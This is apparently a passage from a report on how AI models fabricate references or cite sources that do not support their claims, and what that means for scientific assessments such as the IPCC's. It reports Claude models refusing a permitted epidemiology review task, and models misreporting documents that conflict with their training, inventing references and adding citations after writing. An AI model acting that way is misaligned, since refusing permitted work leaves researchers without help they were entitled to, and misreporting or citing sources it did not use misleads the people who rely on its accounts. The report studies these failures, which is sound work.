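All these models now have successors, and in *NitiBench+*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented just 0.2% of their citations when working from memory. That result may not carry over to the scientific literature, which has millions of entries and grows every day, whereas a statute book is a closed list with regular numbering. The much higher rates that researchers reported for ChatGPT in 2023 are weak evidence about a current assistant with search and reasoning switched on, but they help explain the invented references already in print.

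### Counting fabrications in print

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2,471,758 papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, they kept the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to one specific article. They dropped the other 23%, which were mostly websites, books and reports.

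Software looked up the article behind each identifier and compared it with the title and other details in the reference. A filter removed mismatches caused by formatting faults, and then a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed others, such as informally shortened titles. The system searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Titles found in none of them counted as fabrications, and those that existed under another identifier counted as ordinary errors.

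The result was 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Review articles, which assessment panels rely on, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 for other types.

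Three people checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts and found that 91% of its positive verdicts were right. If this rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the 4,046 would be fabrications. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two critics. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, wanted far more detail about the method. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, objected that the audit did not separate references that a conclusion depends on from incidental ones.

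Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the audit ended, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Because the rate rose so steeply, many of those papers were only months old, and publishers may not have known about the problem. The remedy is also disputed. Two former journal editors argued for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, but Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction is enough when the reference is incidental.

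A second audit in 2026 covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It also drew on PubMed Central, but added arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three repositories where papers often have not yet been peer reviewed. The audit looked for references that could not be matched to any known work, then used a regression to estimate how common hallucinated references were in each collection rather than judge individual papers. It estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 alone, a figure it describes as conservative. The method can miss fabrications in niche journals and heavily mathematical papers, poorly covers fields that omit titles from their references, and may wrongly count a reference as hallucinated when the title is real but other details are garbled.

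That audit also found that most of the increase came from papers in which a small share of references were untraceable, and that rates were highest in fields that had adopted AI quickly. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams. Authors with few earlier publications were overrepresented at first, but that gap had largely closed by 2025. The invented references disproportionately credited prominent and male scholars, so an assessment that copied them would give even more credit to scholars who already dominate the field.

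Review removed some of these references but far from all. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had higher rates of non-existent references, but most such references were in papers the moderators accepted. Among biomedical journals, rates were markedly lower in the most influential tenth and markedly higher in the least influential tenth. In the journals between, 0.11% to 0.24% of references were hallucinated, with no clear link to a journal's influence. Publishers may still be catching many problems before publication. The head of Grounded AI, which sells reference screening, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers.

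### Why the counts differ, and what they say about AI

The second audit's figures are higher than the *Lancet* audit's, even for biomedical journals. The *Lancet* audit found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 1 in 6,900 references was fabricated, or 0.0145%. The second audit's range of 0.11% to 0.24% is about 8 to 17 times as high.

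Much of the gap probably comes from how each team counted. The *Lancet* audit counted only references that had a PubMed identifier and failed a series of checks, so it missed invented references without an identifier. The second audit could include such references, but its total depends on how well the regression separates hallucinations from real works missing from databases. Its overall figure also covers computer science and social science, as well as papers that no journal has reviewed.

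A third estimate suggests the *Lancet* figure is too low for the literature as a whole. For Naddaf and Quill's article, *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 of those cited a work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the publications screened, about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for the same year, though the sample covered all subjects and included books and conference papers.

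Both audits point to a sharp rise, but it is harder to establish how much of it is due to AI. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit could not determine cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, could account for part of the increase. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references. The timing fits AI only loosely. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days to appear, so AI would explain a rise that was steepest from mid-2024 only if authors adopted the tools gradually.

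The second audit has better evidence that AI is responsible. Across arXiv's subfields, estimated hallucination rates rose with estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers with more wording typical of AI text had more untraceable references. This is not proof, because careless authors might be more inclined both to use AI and to neglect their references. Together with what models do in experiments, it makes AI the most likely main cause, but nobody can yet say what fraction of the fabricated references came from a model.

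Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fake papers, found that a paper in a dental journal cited a work under his name that he did not recognise. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested references, and that the team had verified them all but had accidentally included a corrupted one during drafting.

### What the rates would mean for an assessment

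The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or 1 in 24,000. At that rate, a report with 60,000 references, about as many as the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report cites, would contain two or three fabrications. The table applies several other rates to a report of the same size.

| Source of the rate | Share of references | Fabrications per 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit, whole period | 1 in 24,000 | 2–3 |
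| *Lancet* audit, early 2026 | about 1 in 6,900 | about 9 |
| Second audit, mid-ranking biomedical journals | 0.11–0.24% | 66–144 |
| Campbell and colleagues, reasoning on | 1 in 71 | about 850 |
| Mobini and colleagues, high effort, no match found | 6.8% | up to about 4,100 |
| Campbell and colleagues, reasoning off | 21 in 54 | about 23,000 |

The first three rows describe papers whose authors could check their references, and most of those authors may not have used a model to find them. The last three rows describe raw model output. Even the lowest rate of nonexistent references among these is hundreds of times the *Lancet* average, so the audits offer no reassurance to an author who pastes in a model's references unchecked.

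The average of two or three could be too low or too high for an assessment. It could be too low because it covers three years in which the rate rose more than twelvefold, and IPCC authors are drawing on the later, worse part of that period for the seventh assessment. It also leaves out reports and other documents without PubMed identifiers, which assessments often cite. It could be too high because IPCC authors know their fields and chapter scientists check the references. Fabrications also cluster. One 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 in a list of 30, all tailored to its narrow subject and attributed to real urologists. Three fabrications might do no harm if they were scattered through 60,000 references, but they could change a finding's confidence level if they all supported that finding.

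### From a published review to a panel

Suppose a researcher uses a model to draft a review of permafrost emissions, and the model cites a nonexistent study to support a sentence about faster thaw in peatlands. The journal's referees concentrate on the argument and don't catch the false reference. An IPCC lead author then reads the review and could repeat the error in two ways.

The author might copy the invented reference from the review. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. The second audit found a growing number of entries that correspond to no real publication, so a quick search may appear to confirm that the invented work exists. The author might instead cite the review itself. The IPCC chapter's reference would then be genuine and support the sentence, but checking the chapter's references would not catch the invented one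 in the review.

In medicine, other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references from the audit, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to the University of Eastern Finland. In a proper systematic review, a reviewer has to open each included study to extract its results, so they should notice if the study doesn't exist, unless a model does the extraction and makes up the results too. But this check covers only the included studies. WHO panels often use evidence from outside the main review when they weigh costs and feasibility, and IPCC authors mostly work without a formal extraction step.

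Systematic reviews sometimes cite real but unreliable sources. Of 100,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences from 2013 to 2023, 179 cited paper-mill articles that journals had retracted or later retracted. Sixty-one of those citations came after the retraction, so a public warning did not always prevent citation. Most papers with fabricated references carry no warning.

### Cases in official documents

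Fabricated references have appeared in official documents. In late 2025, Retraction Watch reported at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. A US government report on children's health also contained fake citations, and Trump administration officials played them down. Governments own the World Bank, but its paper was not an intergovernmental assessment.

No fabricated reference has been publicly confirmed in an IPCC or IPBES assessment, UNEP's Global Environment Outlook or a WHO guideline. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither audit examined such reports and the IPCC had finished the three main volumes of its sixth assessment by April 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. The seventh assessment will be the first written entirely after chatbots became common.

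## Real sources that do not support the claim

An AI agent answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a PubMed identifier. The identifier leads to a real article about eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, points out that the figure was roughly right and that the agent had named the correct trial in its text.

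A citation is unsupported when its source is real but does not back the claim, and looking up the reference will not expose the problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* asks separately whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A catalogue can answer only the first question. Most unsupported citations are on the right topic, so their titles don't look out of place as an eye study cited for a vaccine claim would. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 11 commercial models as research agents. At least 94% of each model's links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A reviewer has to read the source to find the mismatch, and sometimes has to check one particular table in it.

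### How the mismatch arises

Often the source supports part of the model's sentence, but the model has added a detail. In a test reported in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. The guideline passage it quoted recommends the aspirin but gives no starting week. Other answers turned "should" into "must", or extended advice for patients with diabetes to everyone. Only 2 of about 7,000 claims with a genuine quotation contradicted their source outright.

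A statement can also be correct for a different population, scenario or year from the one claimed. On 8 August 2026 a model confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive and cited the company's website, although Chriss's successor had taken over on 1 March. A model could make the same kind of error in a climate assessment by presenting the weakening of the Atlantic circulation projected under very high emissions as the projection for all scenarios. A quick check could miss this because the number would match the paper.

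A model can also cite papers that only repeat the claim. Suppose the introductions of ten papers all repeat one field study's estimate of permafrost emissions. A model that cites all ten makes one line of evidence look like ten, and an IPCC author could rate the evidence as robust when it is limited.

Models can also write a sentence from memory and attach a citation afterwards. The source may support the sentence, but the model did not base the sentence on it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites an experiment with deliberately altered documents in which up to 57% of one open model's citations were added this way. Newer models do something similar when the documents they retrieve contain a lot of irrelevant material. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test of scientific question answering, GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored only 0.417 out of 1 for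 faithfulness to the documents it cited, because it answered mostly from what it had learned in training.

The PayPal answer comes from Walters and colleagues, who asked models about 225 facts that had changed since their training. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that answer after running one search and opening none of the 18 results. In 53.6% of all search episodes, it answered from only the short extracts that a search engine displays. In a controlled version with seven model set-ups, the cited page contradicted the answer 6.4% of the time when the model had read only extracts, and 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Putting the page directly into the prompt helped further. On 50 questions about footballers' clubs, one open model endorsed the outdated club 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was in the prompt. An author who already has the paper should therefore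 give the model the full text instead of letting it search.

A model may misreport a source that conflicts with what it learned in training, even when it has the text. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet reported official-sounding documents as written only 66.7% of the time when they conflicted with what it had learned, 32 percentage points less often than when they agreed. It often treated the conflicting documents as parody or a thought experiment. An assessment author needs to know what a new study found even when it overturns an accepted estimate, though some suspicion of surprising documents is reasonable because they may be wrong.

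Research agents add another risk because they pass information between several models. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems. Components that summarized one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, while a component that merged all the documents from a search made errors in 62.0%. These rates count missing citations as well as invented content. The merging component was part of Nvidia's system, where 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose when the lead model assembled the text. About 31% of the lead model's errors were claims that its own notes did not support, and the rest were citation errors.

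### Two ways of counting

Researchers usually report either the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations or the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If a model writes four statements with five citations, the first measure is a share of the four statements and the second is a share of the five citations.

| Statement | Citations | What the sources support |
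|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Each supports the whole statement |
| 2 | C and D | C supports it; D is about something else |
| 3 | E | E supports half of it |
| 4 | None | – |

Statements 1 and 2 have full support, so the first measure is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Citations A, B and C support their statements, so the second is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A scorer who accepts partial support would also count E and report 80% for the second measure.

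The second measure, citation accuracy, is easy to inflate. If the model added three more good papers to statement 1, citation accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, but half the statements would still lack full support. A model that cites one source correctly in a page of unsupported claims would score 100%. The first measure is therefore more useful to an assessment panel, which needs evidence for every statement.

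### What the audits found

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported an early large audit of medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They built SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into statements and has a language model compare each with the cited web pages. They put 800 medical questions to seven models, and between about 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement without full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. If the unsupported statements had been spread evenly, an answer with five statements would have had only about a 17% chance of being fully supported (0.7 to the fifth power). Roughly half of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have clustered in particular answers.

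Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools in August 2025, 168 of them debate questions and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. They counted a statement as supported if any source listed with the answer backed it, whether or not the model had cited that source for it. Even under this lenient rule, GPT-5's deep research mode left 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported, Gemini's left 53.6% and Perplexity's left 97.5%. Of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode, 79.1% were accurate.

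The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three or four per answer. Yet the audit counted almost no relevant statements as supported. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant.

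Onweller and colleagues tested models on 130 research questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with sources supporting 76.8% of its cited claims, and GPT-5 Mini did worst of the commercial models, with 38.9%. The researchers also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models combining many sources attribute facts to the wrong ones.

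The scoring may account for some of that fall. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also tested every uncited sentence before it against the same source. Some failures may therefore be sentences the source was never meant to support, and longer reports could contain more of them. Scores were much higher in 2025 on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from that benchmark, so the models and scoring rules probably explain more of the gap than the questions do.

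Jeong's test resembles assessment work more closely because it uses unsettled biomedical questions. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced 4,863 citations. Only 0.7% pointed to sources that did not exist. Of the real ones, 15.9% did not support the claim at all, 46.7% supported it partly, and 37.4% supported it fully. Jeong also had a language model write reference answers. Nearly all the citations in those answers were real, but about 74% did not support the claim, so Jeong did not use the answers as a scoring standard.

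Requiring a quotation makes a citation easier to check, but does not guarantee that the quotation supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In about 87% of the cases where Opus 5 fell short, its claim added details that were not in the quotation, such as the starting week for aspirin.

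Many of those details were in the guideline sections that the model had read. When a second model searched the sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in chatbots, where some claims were supported by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. A low support score can therefore overstate how much of the content is wrong. It still means extra work for a reviewer, who must go back to the source to tell a badly chosen quotation from an invented detail.

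### How reliable the judges are

Language models reached most of these verdicts, because people could not read tens of thousands of sources. The researchers then compared a small sample of the verdicts with human judgements. Three of the six audits in the table report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Audit | Judge | Comparison with people |
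|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 family model | Agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks |
| Onweller and colleagues | Language model | Researchers reviewed 50–100 verdicts to calibrate it |
| Jeong | GLM-5.1, then Claude Opus 4.7 | Kappa of 0.29 and 0.51 with non-experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kappa of 0.86 and 0.81 with two of the researchers, on 70 claims |
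| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Kappa of 0.62 on 50 sentences |

Model judges and human checkers agreed most when the judge had only a short quotation to compare with the claim. They agreed least in Jeong's audit, where the judges read titles and abstracts and the human checkers were not medical experts. Jeong's two model judges agreed with each other much more (0.755), but the first classified 15.9% of citations as not supporting the claim and the second only 10.6%. The human checkers flagged even fewer. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

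Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested models as citation judges. They planted errors in a long report, had a person review the correct verdict for all 624 pairs of claim and source, and ran eight models on the pairs. Kappa for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. People also disagree about support. The human annotators in Hirsch and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other before a third person settled their disputes. The audits establish that unsupported citations are common, but they are too imprecise to rank two tools that differ by a few points.

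### Errors in data extraction

Each cell in an extraction table is also a claim about a source. Extraction is difficult in epidemiology because one paper may report several fatality rates, for different ages, places or degrees of illness. A model has to copy the right number and record which group that number describes.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested this with AgentSLR, software that takes a model through a systematic review. It searches databases, screens titles and abstracts, converts papers to text, screens the full texts, extracts data and drafts a report. The researchers scored screening and extraction but not the report. Their reference standard came from the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College London, whose experts review diseases that WHO considers likely to cause epidemics. The standard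 covers 16,248 articles, with screening decisions for seven diseases and extracted data for four: Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika.

The five models were GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both refused the task, probably because terms about dangerous diseases triggered safety filters. A WHO review team could have the same problem.

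In the screening tests, gpt-oss-120b had a recall of 0.81 when it screened abstracts and then full texts, so it missed about one relevant study in five. Recall rose to 0.92 when people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts. When the model screened every full text with no abstract stage, recall was 0.89, but screening took 2.3 times as long and let in more irrelevant papers.

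The researchers scored extraction with F1, which accounts for both missed and false entries. F1 is twice the number of correct entries divided by the number of model entries plus the number of expert entries. Suppose the experts recorded 10 entries and the model recorded 14, of which 8 were correct. The model missed two entries and added six wrong ones, so its F1 is 16/24, or 0.67.

No model's average score for the content of individual fields exceeded 0.67. The models were better at recognizing that a paper contained relevant data (0.72 to 0.80) than at recording it correctly. They did worst on parameters such as fatality rates and incubation periods, where none reached 0.60. Outbreak records were easier, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on them, but only two diseases had data for that test. Newer models have replaced most of these five, so the scores may understate current systems' abilities.

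Six epidemiologists also reviewed a sample of gpt-oss-120b's output. They judged 77% to 83% of the filled-in fields accurate. This result is more favourable partly because they rated only what the model had entered, not what it had missed. They also found that only 66% of the disease-parameter records and 40% of the transmission-model records were relevant, so many should not have been in the table.

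The paper warns that a model can attach a correct value to the wrong claim, but does not count how often this happened. The epidemiologists noticed one recurring form of this error, where the model failed to separate a paper's new results from earlier results that the paper merely cited. This could distort a meta-analysis by causing it to count a study twice. If a meta-analysis pooled two equally precise studies but counted one twice, as though there were three independent studies, the standard error of the pooled result would be multiplied by the square root of two-thirds, a reduction of about 18%. The result would look more precise than it is, and a WHO review team might not lower the GRADE rating for imprecision when it should.

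### How often people misquote sources

Human authors make citation errors too, and researchers have measured them for decades by comparing citations in medical articles with the original papers. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of all citations misrepresented their source in some way and 11.9% of all citations contained major errors. Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), pooled 46 studies with about 32,000 citations and estimated lower rates, 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones. It found no clear improvement over time.

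The closest figure for models comes from Jeong, who found that 10.6% to 15.9% of real citations did not support the claim at all. In a chapter with 1,000 citations, that would mean about 106 to 159 failures, compared with 80 major errors at the human rate. The comparison is rough because people checked the sources in the human studies, while models judged the citations in Jeong's. The human figures also come from medicine, so IPCC authors may do better or worse. The much lower support scores in Zhang and colleagues' test are not comparable, because one missing detail counts as a failure there, whereas a human checker might class it as minor or ignore it.

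Human and machine errors can also accumulate. Suppose a published review seriously misquotes 8% of its sources, and a model summarizing that review attaches 10.6% of its claims to sources that do not support them. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the claims that pass through both steps will contain at least one error.

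## Searches that miss evidence and do not say so

A lead author could check every citation in a model's summary, find that each source supports its sentence, and still get a false picture of the literature, because the summary can only describe the papers the search found. If the search missed more studies of one kind than of another, the summary will underrepresent the kind it missed more often.

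Suppose 200 studies bear on a claim, and 120 support it while 80 do not. A search tool keeps 95% of the supporting studies and 70% of the others, so it returns 114 and 56. Of the 170 studies the author now sees, 67% support the claim, compared with 60% of the full 200.

Recall, the share of relevant studies kept, is 170 out of 200 here, or 85%. (Medical researchers call it sensitivity.) Even a respectable recall like this does not reveal the distortion, which comes from the gap between the two rates. A tool that kept half of each group would return 60 and 40. Its recall would be only 50%, but the level of support would be correct. A panel therefore needs to know which studies a tool loses as well as how many.

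The gap grows when a search has several steps. If three successive steps each kept 95% of the supporting studies and 70% of the others, about 103 supporting studies and 27 others would remain, and apparent support would reach 79%. A search like this could raise an IPCC confidence level even if every sentence in the synthesis were true.

### Where the studies go

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, measured how many papers were lost at each step of an Elicit search. They used four recent reviews, on the harms of vaping, the cost-effectiveness of exercise programmes, drugs used in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. In February and March 2025 they put each review's question to Elicit's paid version, which searches the Semantic Scholar index, returns the 500 records it ranks as most relevant, and screens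 them against written criteria. The original reviews had included 195 papers in total. The combined results for the four reviews are as follows.

| What happened to the 195 papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Semantic Scholar | 15 | 8% |
| In the index, but not among the 500 records returned | 76 | 39% |
| Returned, but screened out | 34 | 17% |
| Kept | 70 | 36% |

Elicit also found 11 eligible papers that the original reviews had missed. Counting those, its recall averaged 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches.

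Searches miss some evidence because of how the author words the query. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies in a review of glaucoma and hearing loss when given plain keywords, but none when given a Boolean query, which joins terms with "or" and "and". For three other glaucoma reviews, it found 2 of 32 studies, 6 of 14 and 3 of 30.

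Semantic search is better than keyword search at finding relevant papers that use different terms from the query. *Searching smarter, not harder* describes using a tool called Undermind for this purpose. Keyword searches can also lose papers through their filters. In the exercise review, a filter for economic studies removed an eligible paper that the rest of the search had caught. But semantic search could skew the results. The query "evidence that the Atlantic circulation is weakening" is closer in meaning to a paper that reports weakening than to one that reports no trend, so the second paper may rank lower.

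An author can also ask a model to write the Boolean query. De Rijke, van den Hurk and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact*, cite research from 2023 in which such queries had high precision (most of what they returned was relevant) but lower recall (they missed more of the relevant literature). They consider this trade-off acceptable for a rapid review, but an assessment has less reason to accept it.

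**Index coverage.** Semantic Scholar lacked 15 of the 195 papers, the smallest loss in the table. Elicit also found four fertility trials that the original reviewers had missed and that neither of the two main medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase, listed. Authors who run a second tool to fill the gaps should check what it searches. According to Giustini's *Product Review* of Undermind (2025), that tool also uses Semantic Scholar, so a paper missing from the index would be missing from both searches.

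The cut-off at 500 records caused by far the largest loss. Semantic Scholar held 76 of the lost papers, but they ranked too low to make the cut-off. Paywalls can't explain most of these losses, because 51 of the 76 papers were free to read. Lau and Golder point out that this ranking step is less transparent and less reproducible than a database search, where anyone can rerun the query and count the results.

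Elicit's reasons for rejecting the 34 papers at screening included "uncertainties around explicit UK context" and "significant uncertainty regarding publication year", which a person could have resolved by opening the papers. One breast reconstruction study met every criterion, but Elicit rejected it because it scored 4.8 and the software accepted only scores above 4.8. Elicit also accepted nine papers from before 2015 despite an explicit date limit.

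*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports that the published recall of language models in screening ranges from about 46% to 98%, depending on the prompt, the data and the set-up. AgentSLR's 81% falls within that range. People working alone also miss studies, with a recall of 86.6% in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, where 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. This is one reason systematic reviews normally use two screeners.

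Elicit now advertises 97% recall for screening abstracts and 99.5% for screening full texts, and says it can screen up to 40,000 records. The higher limit might matter more than the better screening. In Lau and Golder's test, 91 of the 195 papers never reached the screening step, so even a perfect screener could have kept only the other 104 (53%).

**Reading only the abstract.** A tool that cannot get past a paywall may work from the abstract alone. Some tools do so by design. *Machines like us scientists?* notes that Scopus AI answers from abstracts and bibliographic details, and objects that this overemphasizes the abstract and leaves the original data unexamined. Abstracts tend to feature a study's main result. If a paper's abstract reports a decline in crop yields and a table inside shows no decline on irrigated land, a model with only the abstract will count the study as unqualified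 evidence of a decline. General chatbots may not retrieve paywalled papers at all. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching* summarizes a 2025 test of five chatbots on 30 questions in law, health and library science, in which they rarely retrieved paywalled sources.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and processing text costs money, so many tools pass only a few papers to the model that writes the answer. *AI for IPCC*, Chowdhary's proposal for a climate literature tool, reports that Consensus filters 1,500 papers and synthesizes the top 20, SciSpace uses 5 to 20, and Elicit uses 10, 25 or 40. Constantin's *AI "Deep Research" Tools Reviewed* found that reports from deep research agents typically stopped at about 40 sources. Vendors change these limits often, and newer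 models can take in much more text.

A limit of 20 would matter even if the tool selected papers at random. In the example above, 60% of the 200 papers support the claim, but roughly one time in four, no more than half of a random 20 would support it. The literature would then look evenly split or mostly unsupportive to the author.

### Which studies go missing

A model working from memory favours well-known papers, as Niimi's test of GPT-4.1 showed. Search tools may add to this preference when they follow citations from a few prominent works. Chowdhary's proposed tool would start from well-known papers on each topic in the outlines of the IPCC's next report, then collect the works they cite and the works that cite them. It would also use semantic search to find papers outside that network, which is sensible because a new study that contradicts the accepted view may have few citation links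 to the well-known ones.

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) tested how much of a citation network a model could rebuild without searching. The test used 50 papers on COVID-19 and the 638 records of later work citing them in Dimensions, a bibliographic database. Boudourides gave GPT-4.1 mini the authors, title and year of each paper and asked for up to 20 works that cite it. The model listed 53 works in all, and none matched a record in the database. It listed nothing for 36 of the 50 papers.

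The score of 0 out of 638 overstates the problem, because GPT-4.1 mini is a small, old model and some of the citing papers, from 2025 or later, could hardly have been in its training data. An assistant with a search tool could look up the same links in seconds. The empty lists are more worrying because the prompt's fixed data format left no obvious place to mark an answer as unknown. Anyone who used the output to map the field would see 36 papers that appeared to have no citations, and an IPCC author who relied on that map to find rebuttals of a study would conclude that there were none.

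Boudourides also asked the model to rebuild 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. It recovered 269 of the 2,496 words then current, but none of the 262 marked as obsolete. A thesaurus is very different from the climate literature, but the result fits the same pattern, in which the least common items disappear first.

Language and region are harder to assess. In their background paper for the IPCC's February 2026 workshops, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) note that embedding models are known to perform worse on non-English text, and warn that classifiers may favour data from the richer countries of the Global North. De Rijke and colleagues worry that AI tools, which work best where data are plentiful, could widen the existing gaps in IPCC reports. They add that most of what researchers know about automating evidence synthesis comes from publications in English.

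These are expert warnings, and neither document estimates how much evidence is lost. A French-language study of rainfall in the Sahel might be much less likely to reach an author than an English one, or only slightly less. Almost all of Working Group I's references were in English, so even a mediocre tool could find more non-English evidence than human authors did. In the vaping test, Elicit selected three reviews that failed the original review's criteria because they were not available in English.

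Searches can also return retracted papers. A journal may retract a paper years after publication, and a model trained before the retraction, or a tool that uses an old copy of an index, may still treat the paper as sound. Scopus AI removes retracted publications from its material, but this does not remove their data from meta-analyses that already included them. Human reviewers make the same mistake without AI. Some life-science reviews cited paper-mill articles that had already been retracted.

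### How the tools compare with systematic-review searches

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a continuously updated review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 18 studies that compared 22 AI search tools with search strategies developed by people. The median recall was 17% and the median precision was 7%. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor predictor of any particular tool's recall. The review's latest search was in October 2025, before the current generation of models.

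Canada's Drug Agency compared its usual searches with Lens.org, SpiderCite and Microsoft Copilot on seven finished projects. The UBC Wiki page describes the tools' performance as inconsistent across tasks. The agency recommended that specialists use the tools for particular tasks or types of project.

Research agents, which run many searches in a row, also miss many papers. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, and measured how many of the 3,815 papers cited in those surveys each agent found. OpenAI's o3 found the most, with 20.9%, followed by Gemini with 15.2% and Grok with 12.8%. The other four each found less than 7%. In a later test of three current agents, the best found 25.1%. These agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

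In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey it was being measured against, whose reference list would have given it most of the answers. Even so, a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad search, because surveys are selective and two good ones on the same topic would cite different papers. Systematic reviews are a stricter standard because they set their criteria in advance.

Authors may still use these tools because they leave far fewer records to screen. Reviewers screened 11,904 records to find the 195 papers in Lau and Golder's four reviews, while Elicit's final lists held 191 records, of which 81 were eligible. That makes Elicit useful for a first look at an unfamiliar subject, and Lau and Golder recommend it for preliminary searches and as a supplement to the usual ones. Harasgama and colleagues (2026) found few studies that compared different AI approaches at the same stage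 of a review, so teams have little evidence to help them choose a tool.

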